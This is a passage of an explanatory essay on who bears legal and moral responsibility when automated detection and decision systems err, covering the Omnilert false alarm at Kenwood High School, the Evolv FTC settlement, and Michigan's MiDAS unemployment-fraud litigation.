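In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues tested how people assign blame. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. But when a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants put less of the blame on the machine.

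In a typical case of that kind, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. An official who approves a wrong output is in much the same position as the second driver. The researchers feared that juries would be too lenient when automated cars were at fault, and suggested that national laws might have to set safety standards instead.

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha ran two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 participants. Participants blamed an AI and a human about equally for the same task, but they assigned the human more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present and future duties. This distinction is reasonable because a judge, unlike a program, can promise to be more careful.

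Blame can also depend on whether the operator followed the machine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. A doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. So an operator who wants to avoid blame may have a reason to agree with the software, at least when its advice is conventional.

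All three studies used short, invented or adapted cases in which participants learned exactly who had done what. After a real error, many more than two people may be involved, and they may dispute who did what.

### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home after football practice. Allen was eating Doritos when Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged an image of him. The table, based on the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools and later reporting, shows how the alert reached the police.

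| Time | Who | What they had seen or heard | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff | The alert | Forwarded it to school and police officials |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police official who works with schools | The images | Found no threat and cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal | The original alert and video, but not the cancellation | Reported the alert to the school's police officer |
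| Soon afterwards | The school's police officer | The principal's report | Called the local police precinct, because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer to arrive | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Went to the school |

In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen said that about eight police cars then arrived and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. The students' lawsuit alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four teenagers.

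The district's human check worked, in that its safety staff recognised the error within two minutes. The harm happened because some people who had received the alert didn't receive the cancellation or didn't notice it. The first officer arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation.

The Baltimore Banner reported the principal's account, which the state's Office of the Inspector General for Education included in its investigation. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after talking to the police, who said officers had already cleared the school grounds. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the text message cancelling the alert.

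The principal still made a serious mistake. Under the district's procedure, administrators who are worried about an alert should contact the central safety office. The complaint alleges that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot without checking that the alert was still active, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students.

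But other people had decided that the principal would receive alerts before anyone in the district had reviewed them. The district says principals get these alerts only "for awareness", but it is odd to expect someone to treat a picture of a possible gunman at their school that way. The district could have sent principals only alerts its safety staff had confirmed. That would delay the alert by a minute or two in a real attack, when a principal might need to lock the doors, so the choice isn't obvious. A smaller change would be to stop a cancelled alert from opening, or to display the cancellation across the image.

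The police also had a chance to stop the response. Fifteen people received the alert, and ten worked for the police department, including the official who had helped cancel it. Yet the first officer went to the school to deal with an armed person. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, and that dispatchers check an alert's status and tell officers when a call began with AI. These measures would probably have helped more at Kenwood than better software, because somebody had already corrected the software's error.

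### "Functioned as intended"

Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had "functioned as intended". According to Matthews, the company's position is that the system detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. Omnilert's spokesperson also said the lighting on the bag, among other things, had made it look like a gun. Allen did not think it looked like one when the police showed him the image.

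The company's claim fairly describes the first two minutes of the incident. Some false alarms are unavoidable, and human review exists to catch them. If the incident had ended at 7:06, it would have been a good example of a human in the loop.

The claim is harder to accept for the event as a whole. Omnilert had advertised "human verification" and warning people in danger as parts of the same product, so telling people that a danger is over seems to be part of it too. Baltimore County also budgets $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service, or about $5 per student. Omnilert's staff had reviewed this alert and passed it on. They may have been right to forward a doubtful image to someone who knew the school, but in that case "verification" overstates what they did.

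Superintendent Myriam Rogers also defended the system within days, while community members and lawmakers called for a review, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. The district's first plan for preventing another incident was that administrators would learn whom to contact about an alert and the police would remind officers in schools of the after-hours procedure. By the end of November 2025, the district had retrained all its administrators, and members of the police department had taken part in retraining.

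Retraining was sensible, since a principal who knew the procedure well might not have called the school's officer. But it treats the event mainly as a staff error, which Elish's theory would predict. It also helps only Baltimore County. Omnilert says more than 600 schools use its technology, and a clearer cancellation message could help all of them.

### What the inspector general found

The inspector general published a report on the incident in November 2025, after several complaints that the system was ineffective or discriminatory. It found that Baltimore County's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% had required anyone to notify the police. A year later, the students alleged in their complaint that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, citing the same investigation.

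These two claims are similar but not the same. An alert for a realistic toy gun may deserve a look from safety staff without requiring police. It would be among the inspector general's 99% of alerts that didn't need police and among the complaint's false positives. Omnilert could reasonably call it a success, because the software looks for objects shaped like guns. Matthews notes that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that warranted a closer look, but doesn't say how many. The true share of false positives is therefore unknown, though it is probably high because guns are rare in schools.

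The complaint's figure also leaves out the mistakes that Omnilert's monitoring system caught, which filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged before the district saw them. Of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police. The software on its own was therefore much less precise than the 99% figure suggests. The monitoring looks useful, because without it the district's staff would have had 25 times as many alerts to check.

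The lawsuit alleges that the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a gun. If that probability were accurate, about nine in ten alerts with the same score would involve a gun. Fewer than one in a hundred forwarded alerts needed the police, so either this alert had an unusually high score or the score was a poor estimate of the chance of a gun. Someone deciding whether to call armed officers would learn more from the district's record of past alerts than from the score.

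The district told the inspector general's investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it supplied no attendance logs, so the investigators couldn't verify this. They found that there had been only a few meetings on the alerts and no individual training, though staff could take an online course. Baltimore County couldn't show that it had taught the procedure, which an employer should be able to do when it blames an employee for breaking one.

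The report recommended training school executives and the police twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone would see an alert in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. The report also found, according to WMAR, that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. Cancelling an alert in the school's software may therefore not stop officers already on their way.

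The inspector general concluded that the system "did not show any bias", reasoning that it looks at objects and doesn't consider a person's race or gender. The report attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand and the item he was holding, not to the bag alone. Ignoring race doesn't rule out bias, because software that never records race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for example if dark objects are harder to make out against dark skin in poor light. Checking for this would require comparing false alerts across groups of students, and the published accounts of the report don't mention such a comparison.

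Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. Davis also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Auditing the software couldn't resolve that question, because it concerns the principal's decision.

The district says the system uses "over 7,000 cameras", while the inspector general counted 9,500. The district's figure may be from an earlier stage of the installation, but neither source explains the difference.

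### *Allen v. Omnilert*

On November 17, 2026, Allen and the other three teenagers, Yui-Osa Ogbeide, Devon Thompson Jr. and Keith Winfield III, sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education, and individual school and police officials in the county's circuit court. Robert Williams and Robert Dillon sued only public defendants over their arrests, so this case more directly tests whether a vendor shares responsibility for what officials do with its output.

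The complaint makes different allegations against each group:

- The police unlawfully stopped and searched the students.
- School officials lacked proper safeguards to keep a false alert from bringing armed police.
- Omnilert was negligent in providing its gun-detection services, and its human reviewers missed the error and forwarded the alert.

The students' complaint alleges that school officials "unleashed this technology on their own students" without protections against false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The Lawyers' Committee's press release, *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), also alleges that officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. If the students can prove this, the school system will find it harder to present the incident as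 one principal's mistake. Such proof would also help Omnilert argue that its customer understood the product's limits.

Omnilert's best defence is probably that the alert was cancelled. Its system sent an image to the right people, they correctly decided that there was no gun, and the police came only because a principal acted outside the procedure. The students can answer that Omnilert sends alerts for people to act on, so it was foreseeable that a worried principal would act on one and miss the cancellation.

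Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, says the officials' actions "don't necessarily erase [Omnilert's] own negligence" (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). But the students' lawyers will have to prove a direct link between the product and the harm.

The students want compensatory and punitive damages. They also want a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert's detector, or a similar product, until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. That order would bind the buyers and would not require more accurate software. Although the students accuse the vendor of negligence, they are therefore also treating inadequate procedures and training as dangerous in themselves.

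### The gun that the system missed

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, Omnilert's software had failed in the opposite way at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. The system was running but raised no alert before a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria on January 22, 2025. He killed Josselin Corea Escalante, who was 16, and wounded other students before fatally shooting himself.

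Omnilert says the gunman was too far from the cameras for the system to get an accurate reading. That is plausible, since a distant handgun may take up only a few pixels. But the company had advertised a system that could detect firearms "before a shot is fired", with "unparalleled reliability", and could "turn passive cameras into life-saving tools". A school that read those claims might not have realized how much detection depended on a gunman's distance from the cameras.

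Antonyous Henin, a survivor of the shooting, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on May 1, 2026. According to Security Business, he accuses Omnilert of defective design, failure to warn of known limitations, negligent misrepresentation and violations of Tennessee's consumer protection law. He alleges that the company knew or should have known that camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon could cause the system to miss a gun in a real emergency. Henin is seeking compensatory damages and legal fees, and the consumer claim could triple the damages. No court has found any of these allegations to be true.

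The failure-to-warn claim may matter most, because Henin could win it even if the software worked as designed. Omnilert's explanation about distance may help it against the design-defect claim, but it also makes the warning more important, because a buyer needs to know how near a gun must be to a camera for the system to detect it. Omnilert would have a much stronger defense if it could show that it gave the Nashville district those limits in writing before the district chose which cameras to connect.

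Henin's lawyers also point out that, after the shooting, Omnilert reportedly removed references to reliability from its website and disclosed that false alerts were possible. The lawyers call this an implicit admission that the earlier marketing was misleading. They may not be able to use it that way, because US courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of liability, so that companies can fix a problem without creating evidence against themselves.

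Nobody in Nashville could have served as the human in the loop, because there was no alert to review. A contract that leaves the decision to an official therefore gives the vendor much less protection when its system misses something. The dispute is then about the cameras, which involves the district and the installer. Omnilert's account of Kenwood is that the problem began after the software had worked as intended, and its account of Antioch is that the gun was outside the software's effective range. Both explanations may be true, but they leave it unclear to a buyer what would count as a failure of the product.

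The two lawsuits also put the company under conflicting pressures. A higher alert threshold would make another false alarm like Kenwood's less likely but another missed gun like Antioch's more likely. But the injuries alleged at Kenwood happened after people had corrected the false alarm, so Omnilert and the district could have prevented them without making the software less sensitive. Omnilert could also tell schools how far away the software can detect a handgun without causing more false alerts.

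### An older case without AI

Britain's Post Office had already blamed users of a faulty computer system for the system's errors. From 1999 it required the people who ran its local branches to use Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that contained no AI. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the branch operators responsible, and many of them paid the supposed shortfalls from their own savings. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to the system, most of which the Post Office had prosecuted itself. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the operators had no access to the records that could have provided it. Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. In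 January 2024 Fujitsu's European head told members of Parliament that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation. That May, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of the convictions at once.

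## Law against false claims about a product

A vendor can break US law by misdescribing a product even if the product never hurts anyone. Some of the laws against this are state laws, such as the Tennessee consumer protection law that Antonyous Henin is using against Omnilert. The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can enforce it, so people harmed by a product can't sue under it. In November 2024 the FTC used it against Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company that sells weapons scanners to schools.

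### What makes a sales claim unlawful

Under an FTC policy statement from 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they decide. A vendor can mislead by direct statement, by implication, or by leaving out an important fact. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the vendor meant to deceive.

A vendor must also have adequate evidence for a factual claim before making it. If a company advertises "99% accurate" without testing its product, the claim is unlawful even if a later test shows 99% accuracy.

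The law allows puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no sensible buyer would rely on it. "World-class security" is puffery, but "detects all weapons" is a claim that a buyer can test by carrying a knife through the scanner. According to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*, Evolv promised "Weapons-Free Zones" on its homepage until October 2022, then "Safe Zones" and later "Safer Zones", which is much harder to disprove. "Trustworthy" is also vague, so an agency that buys a system because the vendor called it that can't expect much help from section 5.

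Small print doesn't always protect the vendor, because an accurate disclaimer may not correct a misleading headline that more people read. A company therefore can't always advertise reliability and then point to a manual that leaves all responsibility with the operator. Section 5 also covers advertisements that never become part of a contract, whereas it is up to the customer to enforce a contractual promise like ShotSpotter's 90% guarantee.

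### What Evolv told schools

Evolv's main product, Express, uses electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects that people carry as they walk through it. Software then determines whether to sound an alarm. Evolv sold Express as a faster and more accurate alternative to metal detectors, and by late 2024 more than 800 schools in 40 states had it, according to the FTC.

| What Evolv advertised, according to the FTC | The FTC's evidence against it |
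|---|---|
| Express detects all weapons | It missed weapons in several schools, including a seven-inch knife that a student used in a stabbing in October 2022 |
| It ignores harmless items, so people needn't empty their pockets or bags | It flagged laptops, binders and water bottles, and one school had a 50% false alarm rate after staff raised the sensitivity |
| It cuts labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors | Evolv told schools that a more sensitive setting might need extra staff, and advised them to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand |

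The stabbing took place at Thomas R. Proctor High School in Utica, New York, on October 31. Utica's school district had bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools that March, for about $3.7 million. Peter George, Evolv's chief executive at the time, had repeatedly said that the scanners looked for "all the guns, all the bombs, and all the large tactical knives". BBC News reported that the knife was more than nine inches long, so it was large by either measurement.

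Accounts differ on when Utica raised the sensitivity. The FTC says that school officials did so after the stabbing. But The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023) reports that a police officer had carried a revolver through the scanner twice undetected earlier that month, and that Evolv then told the district to use the highest setting. The scanner later identified a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb. Staff may have changed the setting more than once, but if the scanner was already at its highest setting on October 31, nobody can blame the missed knife on the school setting it too low.

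Evolv denied wrongdoing. It said that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products and that the dispute was about old marketing, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. That description favours the company, because the complaint alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, as summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). However, a deception case is about what a company said, and a scanner that misses some knives may still be worth buying to detect guns.

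### Who pays for a higher setting

According to the complaint, how well the scanner finds weapons "largely depends on the sensitivity level set by the user". Letting the buyer choose the level is reasonable, because a concert hall and a primary school face different risks. The alleged deception was implying that buyers could have high security and quick, easy entry at the same time.

The 50% false alarm rate probably means that half the people who walked through set off a false alarm. It is unlikely to mean that half the alarms were false, because the other half would then have been for real weapons, which would make the scanner remarkably precise. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that the new setting had doubled the rate. In a school of 1,000 students, going from 25% to 50% would add 250 searches before lessons each morning, or about two hours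 of staff time if each search takes 30 seconds.

Records from Dorchester County, Maryland, make the lower figure plausible. Over seven months, its scanners flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans, or 23%, and staff confirmed 123 weapons, one for every 272 alarms (Cera and Koppelman, *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*). The alarm rate can be much lower where people carry fewer laptops and binders. In a New York subway trial reported by the EFF, 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms, about 4%, and found 12 knives and no guns.

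Evolv sometimes suggested that staff do less to resolve alarms. When false alarms held up students in Hemet, California, an Evolv manager told the district that staff only had to "clear the threat(s) and not figure out what alarmed the system". She also recommended not sending students back through the scanner unless necessary, since many were going through two or three times. This speeds up the queue, but staff must then decide that a student is harmless without knowing what the machine detected.

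The Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease on the scanners and $250,000 a year for security staff to run them. Over the lease, the staff will cost more than three times as much as the equipment. Metal detectors need staff too, so this doesn't disprove the 70% saving, but a district that budgeted only for the lease would miss most of the cost. Granite still considers the scanners an effective deterrent.

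### The test report

The complaint's other charge concerned a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi. NCS4's public report in 2022 gave Evolv 2.84 points out of 3, and Evolv advertised the report as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". A longer, private version gave the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. The scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs.

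With only 24 attempts, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 60%. Even at 25%, the system would not be detecting every large knife.

The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test, sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences and worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings. The trade publication IPVM obtained at least 14 drafts of the report and says Evolv also paid for the test (IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*). In one draft, an Evolv employee had deleted the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". NCS4 denied letting Evolv edit the report directly and said it had used tracked changes to collect feedback.

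Evolv said that publishing its scanners' weaknesses would help attackers and that it told customers about them privately. But Brian Nolan, Utica's acting superintendent after the stabbing, said the district had got "really nothing back" when it asked what the scanners could detect. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason not to publish which knives get through, but it doesn't explain why the public report couldn't include a low overall score for knives, or why Evolv called a test it had helped to design "fully independent".

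### What the settlement changed

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a federal magistrate judge signed the order on December 5, 2024. FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the terms. Evolv may not make misleading claims about:

- detecting weapons or ignoring harmless items
- accuracy, false alarms, speed or labour costs, including comparisons with metal detectors
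- tests and their results
- any other important aspect of performance, including its use of AI

Evolv can still make any of these claims if they are not misleading and it already has sound evidence for them. For example, it could advertise that Express finds 95% of handguns at a particular setting if a proper test had shown that. The order is therefore narrower than the EFF implied when it asked what the company would have left to sell without these claims. The rule would be sensible for the whole industry, but the order binds only Evolv.

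The ban on misleading claims about tests is useful in cases like Evolv's. Evolv publicly claimed that a British government body had tested its scanner, then said instead that a private company had "tested and validated" it. The private company told the BBC that it had run tests but had not validated anything, according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*.

The order also let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 1, 2022 and June 30, 2023. It excluded schools or districts that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had deployed additional ones more than 45 days after their first. The reason was presumably that these customers had already seen what they were buying, though a district can buy 15 scanners at once without testing any. Utica, the district in the FTC's best-known example, bought its system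 in March 2022, so it apparently fell just outside the dates.

Evolv offered 65 school customers the right to cancel, and five of them used it, according to the company's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed in March 2026. Those five had 24 scanners in total. Evolv expected the cancellations to reduce its revenue by $0.9 million over two years. Its total revenue rose by 40% in 2025, to $145.9 million.

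One explanation is that the schools were satisfied. Cera and Koppelman interviewed security directors who praised the scanners, including one in Madera, California, who had asked police to test them with "every weapon imaginable". Their article discloses that an investment fund linked to their publisher held Evolv shares, but local news outlets also found districts that wanted to stay with Evolv. Another is that leaving is expensive, because cancelling ends future payments but doesn't pay for a replacement. Utica had spent another $250,000 to replace the scanners in its high school, and it kept those in its 12 other schools because it couldn't afford to remove them.

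Evolv paid no fine and did not compensate schools as a group. It had to refund anything the five departing customers had prepaid for the cancelled period, but it called the amounts immaterial.

The FTC had limited power to demand more. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the agency was using, lets courts order a company to stop unlawful conduct but not to repay money. Section 19 does allow refunds, but in an ordinary deception case the FTC must usually complete its own administrative proceeding first and then prove dishonest or fraudulent conduct in court.

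All five commissioners voted for the case, but they disagreed about the right to cancel. The contracts had no exit clause, so without the order Evolv could have demanded every remaining payment from a school that left. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, called the right to cancel effectively a refund. If she is right, the FTC had no authority to let these schools cancel. Ferguson thought that the FTC was "on the very edge of its authority" but had not crossed it, because the order only stopped Evolv from enforcing, in future, contracts that it had allegedly won by deception.

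Investors may do better than the schools. Shareholders who accused Evolv of misleading them about its products and revenue reached a provisional $15 million settlement in August 2025, and Evolv expects insurers to pay $14 million of it. As of March 2026, the settlement still needed a court's approval, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, was still investigating Evolv's marketing.

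### FTC policy since 2025

The FTC brought the Evolv case near the end of the Biden administration, soon after a group of AI cases called Operation AI Comply. The agency kept pursuing false accuracy claims after Ferguson became chair in January 2025. That April it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general text. Workado agreed to an order that, like Evolv's, requires evidence for such claims.

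The FTC has become less willing to pursue some other AI cases. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders that might unduly burden innovation. That December the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak had opposed the Rytr case from the start. That case concerned what customers might do with a tool, whereas Evolv and Workado had allegedly misdescribed their own products. A vendor therefore still risks FTC action if it invents an accuracy figure, but the risk is probably lower if it describes its system truthfully and officials then misuse it.

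### The False Claims Act

When the US government is the buyer, it has a stronger remedy in the False Claims Act. Congress passed the Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army, and it now covers almost anyone who seeks federal money by deception. The government must prove that a claim for payment was false, or rested on a false statement, and that the falsehood was material to the decision to pay. It must also prove that the seller knew of the falsehood, deliberately avoided learning the truth or recklessly disregarded it. Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't require proof of the seller's state of mind, so a careless vendor may violate it without violating the False Claims Act.

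The penalties are much larger too. Suppose a federal agency pays $1 million for face-recognition software after the vendor presents another product's test score as its own. If the software is worth $400,000, the government has lost $600,000. The court triples that to $1.8 million and adds a penalty of at least about $14,000 for each false invoice. An employee who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money. This matters because a vendor's engineers may be the only people who know how the vendor calculated a figure.

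Most schools and police forces aren't federal agencies, but the act can apply when they spend federal grants. ZeroEyes, for instance, has advertised ways for schools to pay for its gun detection with federal grants. Some states, including New York, have similar laws. New York reimbursed Utica for 93% of the cost of its scanners.

The best-known settlements with technology companies under the False Claims Act concern security flaws, not wrong alerts or matches. In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million over allegations that it had knowingly sold federal and state agencies video-surveillance software that hackers could break into. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in 2025 over similar allegations. The Justice Department maintained that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the flaws. By that reasoning, an invented accuracy figure could be a false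 claim even if it had not yet led to a wrongful arrest, but that use of the act remains largely untested.

A vendor would have good defences in many such cases. An accuracy rate that follows a published method, like ShotSpotter's 97%, is hard to call false even if readers misunderstand it. The Supreme Court also held in 2016 that if the government keeps paying after it learns the truth, that is strong evidence that the falsehood wasn't material. A company in Evolv's position would point out that 60 of 65 schools stayed after receiving a notice about its marketing. That isn't very strong evidence that the marketing didn't matter to them, because keeping an installed scanner is an easier decision than buying one.

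### People who never saw the advertisement

Laws about sales claims are poorly suited to cases where the person harmed isn't the buyer. In January 2024 three advocacy groups, the National Health Law Program, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn, asked the FTC to investigate the consulting firm Deloitte. Deloitte runs the software that Texas uses to decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The groups alleged that the software's errors had caused eligible people to lose coverage, and that Deloitte's practices were unfair as well as deceptive.

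A charge of unfairness fits these patients' situation better. Section 5 also bans practices that cause substantial harm consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm. Somebody who loses insurance because of a software error can't avoid the harm by choosing another system, and has probably never read Deloitte's marketing. But the FTC doesn't have to act on such complaints, and it had announced no case against Deloitte by the end of 2025.

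The FTC's order also gave nothing to Ehni Ler Htoo, the student stabbed in Utica, who suffered injuries to his head, neck, back, shoulder and hand. He had already sued Evolv, its contractor Day Automation Systems, the school district and the city in November 2023, according to Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS' new weapons detectors*. He accuses the two companies of deceiving the district and failing to train the scanners' operators, the district of buying the scanners without proper research, and the city's police of operating them badly.

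Htoo didn't choose the scanner, so his lawyers need to connect Evolv's claims to the district's decision and the district's decision to his injuries. They could argue that the district would have kept looking, or bought ordinary metal detectors, if it had seen the private knife scores. The FTC settlement doesn't help them much with this because Evolv admitted none of the allegations.

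## Suing the vendor for harm in the United States

Someone harmed by a system's mistake can seek compensation from the official who acted on the output, the agency that employs the official, or the vendor. After a benefits scandal in Michigan, people sued all three.

### How MiDAS accused people of fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched to a new computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, helped plan and manage the project. FAST Enterprises adapted its commercial software for the agency.

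MiDAS used logic trees, which are fixed series of if-then rules, according to the appeals court opinion on FindLaw. When it flagged possible fraud, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply.

Many of the suspicions came from "income spreading", or averaging someone's pay over a quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaged over the quarter, her pay is $500 a week, so she seems to have been working while she claimed benefits. If the questionnaire goes to an online account she no longer checks, she is labelled a fraudster without knowing anyone suspected her.

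The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. By then the system had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

Staff had taken some part in roughly 28,000 other cases. According to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454 of these, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged the person's quarterly wages. Staff clearly let thousands of errors through, but the gap between 93% and 47.5% doesn't measure how many they caught, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start.

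The state took money from people's wages and tax refunds to recover the supposed debts. Some people faced penalties of 400%, according to Deadline Detroit.

### Suing the official

The main federal law for such cases is section 1983, a civil-rights statute that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while using state authority. In March 2017 several claimants used it to sue three companies and 19 agency employees in *Cahoo v. SAS*. They argued that Michigan had taken their property without due process, which requires fair notice and a chance to respond.

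Officials have a strong defence called qualified immunity. They don't have to pay damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right, which usually means that a court had already ruled similar conduct unlawful. This test is hard for people harmed by new technology to meet, because there may be no earlier case like theirs.

The novelty of MiDAS did not protect the officials at first. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, ruled that the state had to offer a hearing before cutting off benefits, whether a person or a computer made the decision. But that ruling assumed the claimants' allegations were true. By June 2023 only four plaintiffs and two officials remained, and the evidence showed that the state had not cut off benefits any of the four were still receiving. It had accused them after their benefits had ended and taken their money months or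 years later, after they had had a chance to appeal. No earlier case clearly prohibited this, so the court granted both officials immunity without deciding whether the procedure was constitutional.

One of the two, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud findings and that the agency had ignored him. The other, the agency's former director, had argued to the US Labor Department that federal rules allowed automatic findings. Immunity protected both equally because the court did not have to decide how much either was to blame.

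### Suing the agency

A state agency has even more protection. Under sovereign immunity, people generally can't sue a state for damages in federal court unless it consents or Congress has validly removed its immunity. The Supreme Court also held in 1989 that a state isn't a "person" that can be sued for damages under section 1983.

Cities and counties don't have this immunity, but a city isn't liable under section 1983 just because an employee broke the law. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the plaintiff must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A city order to arrest everyone the face-recognition software matched would meet that test, but one detective's decision to ignore a sensible rule usually wouldn't. A written rule that matches are only leads, like Jacksonville Beach's, can therefore help a city in court even if its officers don't follow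 it. The plaintiff can answer that the city failed to train its officers, but must normally show that the city knew of the danger and disregarded it.

Michigan's claimants got around the state's immunity by bringing a separate case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in state court under Michigan's constitution. They sued in 2015, and in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). Many states don't allow such damages claims, so claimants elsewhere may not have this option.

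### The case against MiDAS's vendors

The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so anyone who sues a company under section 1983 must show that it was acting for the state. A government contract alone isn't enough. In the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022), Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected FAST's argument that it had merely supplied software. Employees of FAST and CSG had worked alongside state staff, used state email addresses and answered partly to a state manager, and Lawson concluded that both companies were "entwined" with the agency.

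This reasoning would be much harder to apply to a vendor that sells a police force a login to an online service. The rule may also have an unfortunate effect, since a vendor that works closely with an agency is more likely to learn about its mistakes but is also easier to sue under section 1983.

The companies argued in several ways that people, not their software, had made the decisions. In December 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded their argument that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury because MiDAS had not "entirely adjudicated" their claims. Lawson rejected that argument. The companies also argued that they could not have caused the harm because the agency had the final say.

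Lawson answered the second argument in the March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. A company can still be liable for someone else's decision if it was foreseeable. The state had relied on CSG to draft its request for proposals, which called for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". CSG had also recommended averaging people's earnings when better information was missing. A jury could conclude that the false findings were a foreseeable result of this advice.

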